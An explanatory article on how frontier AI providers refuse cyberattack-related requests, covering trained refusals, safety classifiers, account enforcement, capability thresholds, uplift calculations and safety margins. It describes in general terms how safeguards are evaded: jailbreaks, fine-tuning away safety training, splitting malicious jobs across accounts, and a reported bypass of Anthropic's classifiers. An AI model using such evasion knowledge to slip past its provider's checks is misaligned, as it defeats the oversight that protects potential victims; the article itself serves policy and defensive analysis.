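# Cyber refusals in frontier AI models and their effect on attackers

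## What a cyber refusal is and why it is hard to get right

A cyber refusal occurs when an AI model, or the system its provider runs around it, declines a request because the answer could help someone attack a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable ("frontier") models train them to decline some requests, run separate software that blocks others, and suspend customers who keep trying. They also make exceptions, because people who defend computers need much of the same help as attackers. A provider can therefore err by helping an attacker or by turning away someone with a legitimate request (a false positive), and reducing one error tends to increase the other. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely hurting defensive work.

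### The vocabulary of an intrusion

The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, application or network that is open to exploitation or misuse. *Explore Terms*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an exploit as a technique for breaching the security of a network or system in violation of its security policy. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Malware is a program that someone covertly places on a device to compromise its data or software. Ransomware is malware that locks up the victim's data until the victim pays. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or access, usually with an email from someone posing as a legitimate business.

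In a penetration test, evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's defences. NIST adds that testers often launch real attacks on real systems, with the same tools and techniques as attackers. A penetration test differs from an attack because the system's owner has agreed to it.

An intrusion happens in stages. The attacker studies a target (reconnaissance), prepares tools, gets in, and sets up a way to return. The attacker then gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, collects data, and copies it out (exfiltration) or does damage. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, divides this process into 14 attacker goals in its ATT&CK matrix. Defenders often call the sequence a kill chain, because an attacker who is stopped at one stage may not reach the later ones.

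*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, advises companies to work out which stages of an attack hold attackers back most and to concentrate safeguards there. Refusing help with a step that attackers already find easy achieves little. The early stages, such as reconnaissance and tool-building, happen outside the victim's network, where the victim mostly cannot see them, but a provider can if the attacker is using its model for the work.

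### Why intent is rarely visible in a request

Suppose someone pastes in the code that handles logins for a web application and asks a model to find the vulnerabilities. The application's owner would send this request to fix the flaws, and an intruder with a copy of the code would send the same request to exploit them. The correct answer is the same list of flaws in both cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly this case, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", to explain why the company's restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith. The word "my" doesn't show who owns the code, since an intruder can type it too. With open-source software the intruder doesn't even need to lie, because anyone may download the code and look for flaws, and many people do so in order to report them.

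The two users differ in whether they have permission and what they do next, neither of which is in the text. CISA defines an intrusion as an *unauthorised* act of bypassing security mechanisms and exfiltration as an *unauthorised* transfer of information, so a provider that sees only the technical steps cannot tell whether either term applies. Drawing on experience of fighting malware, Zeltser argues in *What is Malware?* that a program counts as malware less because of its capabilities than because of how an attacker uses it.

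Cybersecurity knowledge is usually called dual use because it serves both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence as defensive work whose techniques can also cause harm. These tasks make up much of security professionals' daily work.

If the same user goes on to ask for a working exploit, and then for help running it unnoticed against a company they have no evident connection with, an innocent explanation becomes less likely. It is still possible, since a hired penetration tester might ask for all of this. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that screening often has to draw on context such as who is asking, what kind of target is involved, and whether the help would remove a real obstacle for an attacker. It also warns that attackers can split a malicious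 job into harmless-looking requests or spread it over several accounts, which removes much of that context.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because most people who ask security questions are presumably not criminals. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests to find flaws in code, and 100 of them come from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and only 2% of everyone else's would stop 90 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attackers would have done with those 90 answers, and on how much the legitimate users lose by not getting theirs.

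### Four places where a provider can say no

How much a provider can control the use of its model depends first on how it releases the model. With a hosted model, users send requests to the provider's servers, so the provider can screen requests, keep logs and block users. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download, run and modify them.

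The provider of a hosted model can refuse at four main points. OpenAI used all four for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it launched in February 2026.

- Training. The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, or to give a safer partial answer. The resulting tendency, a trained refusal, sits in the weights.
- Classifiers. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and outputs and block or flag those they score as harmful.
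- Account enforcement. The provider tracks an account's behaviour over time, sends serious cases to human reviewers, and can suspend the user.
- Access rules. The provider decides who may use which capabilities, and may offer verified access, meaning fewer refusals for users who have proved their identity and purpose.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training is the only one of the developer's safeguards that remains. Someone running the model on their own hardware sends nothing through the developer's classifiers and has no account for the developer to suspend, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can add safeguards, but an attacker can avoid that company.

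The remaining layer, safety training, can also be removed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which here means further training on harmful examples. On both hosted and open-weight models, a user can also try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In principle, a sturdier option would be to keep the model from having the dangerous knowledge at all, for example by making it "unlearn" particular skills after training. The Forum describes such methods as largely experimental and not widely used for cyber. Because attackers and defenders use the same skills, these methods would presumably make the model less useful to defenders too.

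Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show how much a refusal can depend on safeguards outside the model's weights. Anthropic explained that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The same model may therefore answer a request for one customer that it refuses for another. If the weights behind such a pair became public, any protection that came from the surrounding system would be lost.

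### How the stakes rose

Before 2025, the help attackers could get from models was mostly small, such as short pieces of code, explanations or the text of a phishing email. An attacker who was refused could usually replace that help with a search engine or an evening's work. According to OpenAI, models have since gone from completing a few lines in a code editor to working on their own for hours or even days. A model working this way is an agent, which runs commands, reads the results and decides on the next step without waiting for a person. An agent can therefore carry out parts of an intrusion as well as explain them.

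OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though every new model might reach "High" cyber capability on its internal risk scale. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

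GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed 8. This evidence was not decisive, because a scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks had no defenders watching them. The model also solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage operations by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI presented the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the model "hits 'high'".

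When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August, it reported that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its forthcoming Astra model. A model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the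 Critical threshold. By December 2026, the strongest public models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

These models have become more useful to defenders as they have become more dangerous. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software is about the most useful tool that software's maintainers could have, provided they find the flaws before attackers do. Wrongly refusing a request or wrongly answering one therefore does more harm now than when models could only write snippets of code.

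### What a refusal has to achieve

An attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request, try a jailbreak, open another account, move to a competitor's hosted model, download an open-weight one, or go back to ordinary hacking tools. Moving to another model or tool is called displacement, and it means that blocking a request does not necessarily prevent an attack. A refusal matters only if it leaves the attacker slower, poorer, less capable or easier to catch.

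How much a refusal hinders an attacker depends on the model's uplift, meaning what the attacker can do with it beyond what other available tools already allow. If a free model does the job nearly as well, a refusal by the better model removes little uplift, however reliable it is, but if the alternatives fail at some necessary stage of the intrusion, the same refusal could stop the attack. Uplift also changes over time. OpenAI expects powerful dual-use capabilities to spread rapidly, and for the medium term it puts more weight on helping defenders. On that view, refusals mainly delay attackers, which is useful if defenders use the time to patch.

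Making attackers easier to catch can conflict with the other three. An attacker using a hosted model leaves logs that investigators can use. If the model refuses firmly enough, the attacker may switch to an open-weight model on their own machine. Their work could then be slower and worse, but the provider would no longer see it.

The effect surely also differs between attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most company safety frameworks concentrate on low-skilled people whom a model might enable to carry out sophisticated attacks. They generally set no thresholds for expert, well-resourced groups, which may gain less from a model at first but can do the most harm. A novice who is refused may not know what to try next, whereas a state-backed team can probably afford to run its own models.

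OpenAI found that the most serious cyber risk is best judged by whole operations or campaigns, which can combine many capabilities over a long period, rather than by single actions. But trained refusals and classifiers mostly act on one request or conversation at a time. Blocking thousands of a campaign's requests might delay it by only an afternoon, while blocking a single request could stop it if the attackers had no other way forward at that stage.

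## Deciding which cyber requests to refuse

A provider has to write down which requests to refuse before it can train a model to decline them or build a classifier to block them. Anthropic published its list when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after the June suspension. The list covers the cyber classifiers around the model and sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. OpenAI's published rules are shorter, but the company has also set formal thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. Both companies refuse to help with ransomware and will help with patching, but they differ over some of the work in between.

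### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic wants its classifiers to block every request in the *prohibited* category, such as requests to build ransomware, sabotage a power or water system, or write or debug malware. Its reason is that attackers gain far more from this help than defenders do. Anthropic admits that this reason fits a few of the prohibited activities badly. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network, for instance to test whether their alarms go off. Anthropic prohibits both anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

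*High-risk dual use* covers penetration testing, exploit development, and moving from machine to machine inside a network. Professionals do all of this with the owner's permission, but a classifier usually can't detect that permission. Anthropic therefore expects to block these requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy. Ordinary users are blocked just as they are for prohibited requests, but verified defenders might eventually get an exemption.

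The *low-risk dual use* category covers activities used more for defence than attack, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and testing TLS (the protocol that encrypts web traffic) for research. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose.

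*Benign* requests carry little or no chance of abuse. They include writing secure code, installing patches, analysing logs and asking about historical vulnerabilities. If a classifier blocks one of these, Anthropic counts the block as a probable false positive.

Some benign and prohibited entries are hard to tell apart. Reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works) is listed as benign, while debugging it is listed as prohibited. But an analyst studying a captured sample and the malware's author might use the same words to ask why it crashes on a test machine.

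Anthropic leaves several kinds of wrongdoing out of the scheme, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these out-of-scope activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. The scheme therefore prohibits an email that delivers malware but leaves a message that talks someone into a bank transfer to a different system. This seems a sensible way to divide the engineering, since a fraudulent letter contains nothing technical for a cyber classifier to detect, but it is a poor guide to harm because fraud without malware can also ruin people. By contrast, one of Meta's three cyber thresholds concerns widespread economic damage from fraud and scams at scale, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

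### OpenAI's rules for requests

OpenAI's policy depends more on how much the model does by itself. The policy in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows users to learn about cybersecurity, debug code, automate a company's security operations, and search code for vulnerabilities if the search is "human-led". It prohibits malicious work, such as developing advanced malware and deploying it indiscriminately. It also prohibits some dual-use research, such as "long-horizon agentic vulnerability research and chained exploitation against live third party systems". This means having an agent hunt for flaws over many steps, and linking several exploits into one attack on someone else's working system.

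That wording leaves it unclear whether an agent may run a long search of the user's own code. The same document describes a real-time monitor that blocks "scaled agentic vulnerability research" for anyone outside the trusted access programme, and the description includes no exception for the user's own code. OpenAI focuses on long agentic work because it thinks an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of turns with a model to benefit much.

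Each company may therefore block some searches for vulnerabilities that the other allows. If a researcher working through difficult code with a model asks for help locating a flaw that normally only a top expert would find, Anthropic aims to block the request, whereas OpenAI's wording appears to allow it because a person is leading the work. If someone sets an agent to sweep a thousand projects for simple flaws, the work would probably fall into the low-risk category on Anthropic's list because other tools can find the same flaws, but OpenAI's monitor could block it as scaled research.

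OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company added for accounts it assesses as higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard policy typically allows, so an account's history can change whether the model refuses the same request.

OpenAI's default settings are stricter about exploits than its written policy suggests. The company tested how often its models would complete proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a given flaw. With the default safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of these tasks and Astra 2.4%. With the looser settings for verified defenders, they completed 90% and 92% respectively, so the models clearly had the skill and the default safeguards were blocking its use. In a separate test of advanced security requests, including bypassing logins and gaining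 higher privileges, Sol responded to only 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Anthropic's high-risk category covers much the same work, so an unverified user asking for an exploit should expect a refusal from either company.

### High, Critical and other thresholds

The rules above sort requests. A capability threshold sorts models, and determines how much protection a model needs before customers can use it. For OpenAI's High and Critical levels, the exact wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) matters:

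- A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition gives two ways of doing this: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".
- A model with tools is Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", starting from "only a high level desired goal".

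OpenAI introduces the two routes to High with the word "including", so they are examples, and a model could presumably qualify by removing some other bottleneck. OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" or "many", so two careful evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. The 2025 text also commits the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might be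 Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Critical rating required stronger safeguards before release, and the release followed two days later.

Google DeepMind's threshold is much less specific than OpenAI's. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of company thresholds as of January 2026, a Google model reaches the first cyber level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This leaves Google more room for judgement because it doesn't specify a technique or type of target. Amazon's threshold is more explicit about the baseline, requiring a model to give a moderately skilled person material uplift beyond publicly available research and tools. Almost all the companies' thresholds refer to some form of uplift, usually with a qualifier such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum notes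 that nobody has settled how much uplift these words require.

### Three tests for a refusal

The published rules rest on some mixture of three considerations: whether attackers benefit more than defenders, how severe the harm could be, and how much uplift the answer gives. A simplified calculation shows how they fit together. Let *a* be the share of people making a certain request who are attackers, *u* the amount by which an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, *H* the harm from a successful attack, and *L* what a legitimate user loses from a refusal. Refusing is worthwhile if

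*a* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *a*) × *L*.

Suppose one requester in a thousand is an attacker, an answer raises the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and a successful attack costs $1 million. Answering then causes an expected $200 of harm per request. If a refusal costs a legitimate user $50 of extra work, the provider should refuse. No provider knows these numbers with any precision, but the calculation helps show what each test leaves out.

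**Lopsided benefit** compares what attackers gain with what defenders lose. It explains the extremes of Anthropic's list well, since hardly any legitimate user needs working ransomware and hardly any attacker needs help installing patches. Anthropic also tolerates ordinary vulnerability finding on this basis. Security researchers have long held, as does the US government, that defenders gain more from a responsibly disclosed flaw than attackers do. But that argument depends on the finder reporting the flaw. An attacker who finds one with a model's help will keep quiet, so the argument applies to model-assisted searches only if enough defenders run similar ones and fix the flaws first.

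The balance can also change as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI justified broad access to dual-use help by saying that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. Less than two months later, it released Astra, its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders may have an advantage.

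The severity of the possible harm can justify refusing a request even when very few of the people making it are attackers. OpenAI's threat model focuses on three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. Anthropic also lists security assessments of industrial control systems and financial infrastructure as high-risk, though the people requesting them may well work for the power company or the bank.

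Severity alone doesn't explain which requests developers refuse, however. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far short of that, but few people would want a model to help with it, and OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. Anthropic prohibits help with defacing websites, which usually causes embarrassment rather than serious damage, probably because defenders have almost no use for such help.

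**Uplift**, the *u* in the calculation, differs from the other two in depending directly on what other companies have released.

### Why uplift makes the line move

If, in the same example, someone releases an open-weight model nearly as good as the provider's own, the attacker can use that instead. The uplift from an answer then falls from 20 percentage points to 2, and the expected harm falls from $200 to $20. If a refusal still costs a legitimate user $50, the provider should now answer, even though neither the request nor its own model has changed. If the potential harm were $100 million, however, the expected harm would still be $2,000, and the provider should still refuse.

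Anthropic's categories allow for this change over time. They treat finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. Conversely, if a provider's new model is well ahead of its rivals, the provider has more vulnerability finding to block.

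The rule is hard to apply because the provider can't tell from a request to find flaws in code how obscure those flaws will be. It has to guess from the target or check the model's findings before the user sees them. It also has to track what other developers' models can find.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as available. If a rival's hosted model could find a flaw but its safeguards would block the request, an attacker can't simply switch to it. If two companies each treated the other's model as freely available, both could conclude that their own model's answers add little and loosen their safeguards. A sounder comparison would count what attackers can get from a rival's model with its safeguards in place, plus what open-weight models can do.

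OpenAI has partly guarded against this kind of slide. When it decides which categories of risk to track, it considers whether someone could already cause the harm with existing tools, such as those available as of 2021. A 2021 baseline doesn't rise with each new model. But OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

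When a good alternative appears, defenders can use it too, so a refusal harms them less than before. The usual argument for relaxing refusals also omits this. If the legitimate user's loss in the example fell from $50 to $5, refusing a request with $20 of expected harm would still be worthwhile. Whether the loss falls that far depends on practical matters, such as whether an employer allows staff to run an unfamiliar model on its code.

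### Five requests about one old vulnerability

Log4Shell makes a useful test case because so much about it is public. Here is how Anthropic's lists would sort five requests about it.

| Request | Category | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the flaw works | Benign | Answer |
| Check one's own code for it | Low-risk dual use | Answer, unless the safety margin catches it |
| Patch it | Benign | Answer |
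| Write an exploit for it | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Build it into ransomware | Prohibited | Block |

OpenAI's rules probably give the same results. They permit education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws, and prohibit malware. A single exploit for a test machine doesn't clearly fall under the written prohibition, but the default safeguards block nearly all proof-of-concept work.

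The exploit request is the most debatable of the five. A defender may want an exploit to confirm that a patch holds, and working exploits for Log4Shell have been public for years, so an attacker gains very little from another. If the decision depends on uplift, the model should probably write it. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation in general because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or from the patches themselves. That reason is strong when a flaw has just become public and most servers are still exposed, but much weaker for Log4Shell, which was disclosed in 2021. An exception for old flaws would help defenders, but the provider would have to judge how many vulnerable systems remain, and an attacker could still save some time by having a model adapt the exploit to a particular target.

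Helping a user check code for the flaw is easier to justify. The user may be lying about owning the code, but free scanners do the same job, so a refusal would barely hinder an intruder. Explaining the flaw or writing a patch for it is even easier to justify.

Uplift can't be the only test for refusal, as the ransomware request shows. Criminals already have both the ransomware and the exploit, so a model that combined them might add little. Refusing is still right because legitimate users lose nothing that matters. A team rehearsing its response to an attack, for example, can use a harmless imitation.

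### Withholding attacks on cryptography

In December 2026, the two companies extended their restrictions to the mathematics of cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a line of code can't fix them. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

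This is a change from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in production. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 also put research testing of protocols such as TLS in the low-risk category. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so the potential harm is far greater.

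The case for refusing is unusually strong on all three tests. An attack that only two laboratories are known to have found would give an outsider a great deal of uplift, and the systems at risk are everywhere. Secrecy also harms defenders less than usual. They normally need the details of a flaw to fix it, but here the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, which they can do without knowing how the attacks work. Those standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to them in the first half of 2027.

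The refusals could still hinder legitimate cryptography research. As Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge, a cryptographic system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and academics make many of those attempts. The companies haven't published a list of the requests they will now refuse, so it is unclear whether a researcher could still get help looking for weaknesses in a widely used cipher. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If an adversary does find the same weaknesses, the refusals will have given people time to replace the vulnerable systems, and the benefit will depend on how quickly they do so.

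## Enforcing the refusal

Providers of hosted models enforce their rules at several points. Classifiers screen a request as it arrives, the model answers or declines, and classifiers screen the answer as the model writes it. The provider may also review the exchange later and act against the account. These checks use different information and miss different things. A provider can change some of them within days, but changing others requires a new model.

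### Refusal learned in training

To train a refusal, a developer has the model practise on many requests and rewards the responses that follow its policy. This training now needs to cover actions as well as answers, because a model working as an agent could refuse a question about an attack and then carry out the same attack during a coding task. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has therefore also trained its models in simulated working environments built from records of real security-related use.

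The model has the most complete information about a single exchange: the conversation, the files the user supplies, the output of each command and its own earlier steps. But it usually can't check who the user is or what they did earlier from another account, so it usually can't verify a claim of permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

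Trained refusal works well on ordinary material. OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.981 out of 1 for cyber safety on conversations drawn from real use, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. It works much less well against people who set out to defeat it. With its other safeguards off, Sol refused only 59% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, while Astra refused 91.5%, OpenAI found. (The attack prompts targeted earlier models, so the comparison probably flatters Astra.)

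Training a model to refuse more attackers can also make it refuse more defenders. Anthropic found that in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI warns that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

Trained refusals are the slowest layer to correct, because changing them requires more training and new tests. OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber for approved security professionals, but researchers kept running into refusals, and the remedy was a successor model. OpenAI partly avoided this delay with Astra by training it with both a standard refusal boundary and a stricter one for higher-risk accounts, so the company can switch an account between them immediately. Adding any other boundary would still require more training.

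### Classifiers on requests and answers

OpenAI screens every conversation with Sol or Astra in two steps. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower model, called a safety reasoner, which classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if OpenAI rates that type as high risk. This presumably saves much computing, since most conversations concern neither subject and never reach the slower model.

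For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. In principle, this could catch a request whose wording hides its purpose, because the model still has to work out the harmful answer internally. But activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

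OpenAI measured the whole screening system on deliberately difficult cases, some borderline, some from real use and some synthetic. For GPT-5.6, it caught 80.6% of the cyber cases it should have flagged, compared with 94.8% for biology. Checking cyber prompts alone caught 74.9%, and checking the model's output alone caught 79.8%. Adding the prompt check to the output check raised the rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the two checks mostly miss the same cases. Ordinary attacks may be easier to recognise than these test cases, so the system may miss fewer than a fifth of them. OpenAI published no false-positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how often the system wrongly flags legitimate use.

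OpenAI also reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the blocked activity was actually harmful, because a system that blocked more of everything would produce the same result. OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can hinder benign users.

Adding a classifier to a trained refusal helps most when the two fail on different requests. Suppose the trained refusal misses 10% of malicious requests and the classifier misses 20%. If the failures are independent, only 2% get past both. If the classifier misses every request that the trained refusal misses, 10% still get through, the same as without the classifier. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. In the cyber part of its system card, OpenAI does not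 say whether it does the same.

Providers can change a classifier much faster than they can change the model. After the US government's directive of June 2026, Anthropic took about two weeks to train and test a classifier against the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. The new version blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A provider can also make a classifier less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update after launch that made the biology classifier flag far fewer harmless requests.

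Anthropic has since loosened part of its cyber boundary as well. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, it kept Fable 5's safeguards, except that any user could now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships, because attackers use such searches more often than defenders do. Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 in September. This overrides its earlier aim of blocking searches for flaws that only a top expert would find, at least where the user has the source code.

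The new rule treats possession of the source code as a rough sign that the user has a right to examine it. That is reasonable for a company's private code but uninformative for open-source software, which anyone can download. The commentator thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favours firms that release only compiled binaries. The rule came with far fewer interruptions. On FrontierBench, a coding benchmark, the classifiers triggered on 42% of tasks for Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never triggered on that benchmark.

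### The safety margin

A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so the provider must choose which mistakes it prefers. In one common method, the classifier scores how harmful each request looks, and the provider blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users. Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting the cut-off low. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the cut-off may unlock only harmless material within the margin.

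This example uses assumed numbers. Out of 1,000,000 sessions, 1,000 are malicious and the rest are legitimate. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 4%.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions stopped | 950 | 990 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 50 | 10 |
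| Legitimate sessions blocked | 19,980 | 39,960 |
| Legitimate sessions blocked per malicious one stopped | 21 | 40 |

Widening the margin from narrow to wide stops 40 more malicious sessions and blocks 19,980 more legitimate ones, or about 500 for each extra malicious session. The last row understates this ratio because it also averages in the malicious sessions that the narrow margin already stops at a lower ratio. Even with the narrow margin, fewer than one blocked session in 20 is malicious.

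Whether blocking 500 legitimate sessions to stop one attacker is too many depends on the harm. Under the earlier assumptions of 20 points of uplift and $1 million of damage, each attacker who gets through causes an expected $200,000 of harm. If a blocked session costs a legitimate user $50, blocking 500 of them costs $25,000, so the wide margin is worthwhile. If a rival model has cut the uplift to 2 points, the expected harm falls to $20,000, and the wide margin costs $5,000 more than it saves.

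Providers haven't published the figures needed to do this calculation for a real model. The nearest is from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports the company's statement that Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions. That makes the example's 4% plausible for a wide margin. But Anthropic's figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and it doesn't separate attackers from other users.

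Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch, and it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model has stronger cyber skills. Yet it reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, although Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's. A wider margin could coexist with fewer false positives if the classifier got better at telling requests apart while Anthropic set it more cautiously. But Anthropic here defines false positives as blocked uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. The comparison may therefore leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, although these refusals matter just as much to the user.

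### A block or a weaker model

Once a classifier has flagged a request, the provider can refuse it or have a less capable model answer it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and told the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, customers could also choose to have Fable 5 refuse instead. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex choose whether to retry a flagged prompt on a less capable model.

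This fits the argument from uplift, because Opus 4.8's answer gives an attacker nothing new if everyone already has access to the model. The hand-over then withholds only what Fable 5 would have added, and a legitimate user still gets some help. Suppose the weaker answer cuts the cost of a wrongly flagged session in the calculation above from $50 to $10. The 500 extra blocks then cost $5,000 instead of $25,000, and the wide margin is again worth its cost even at the lower level of uplift. A hand-over lets a provider screen more cautiously at the same cost to its users.

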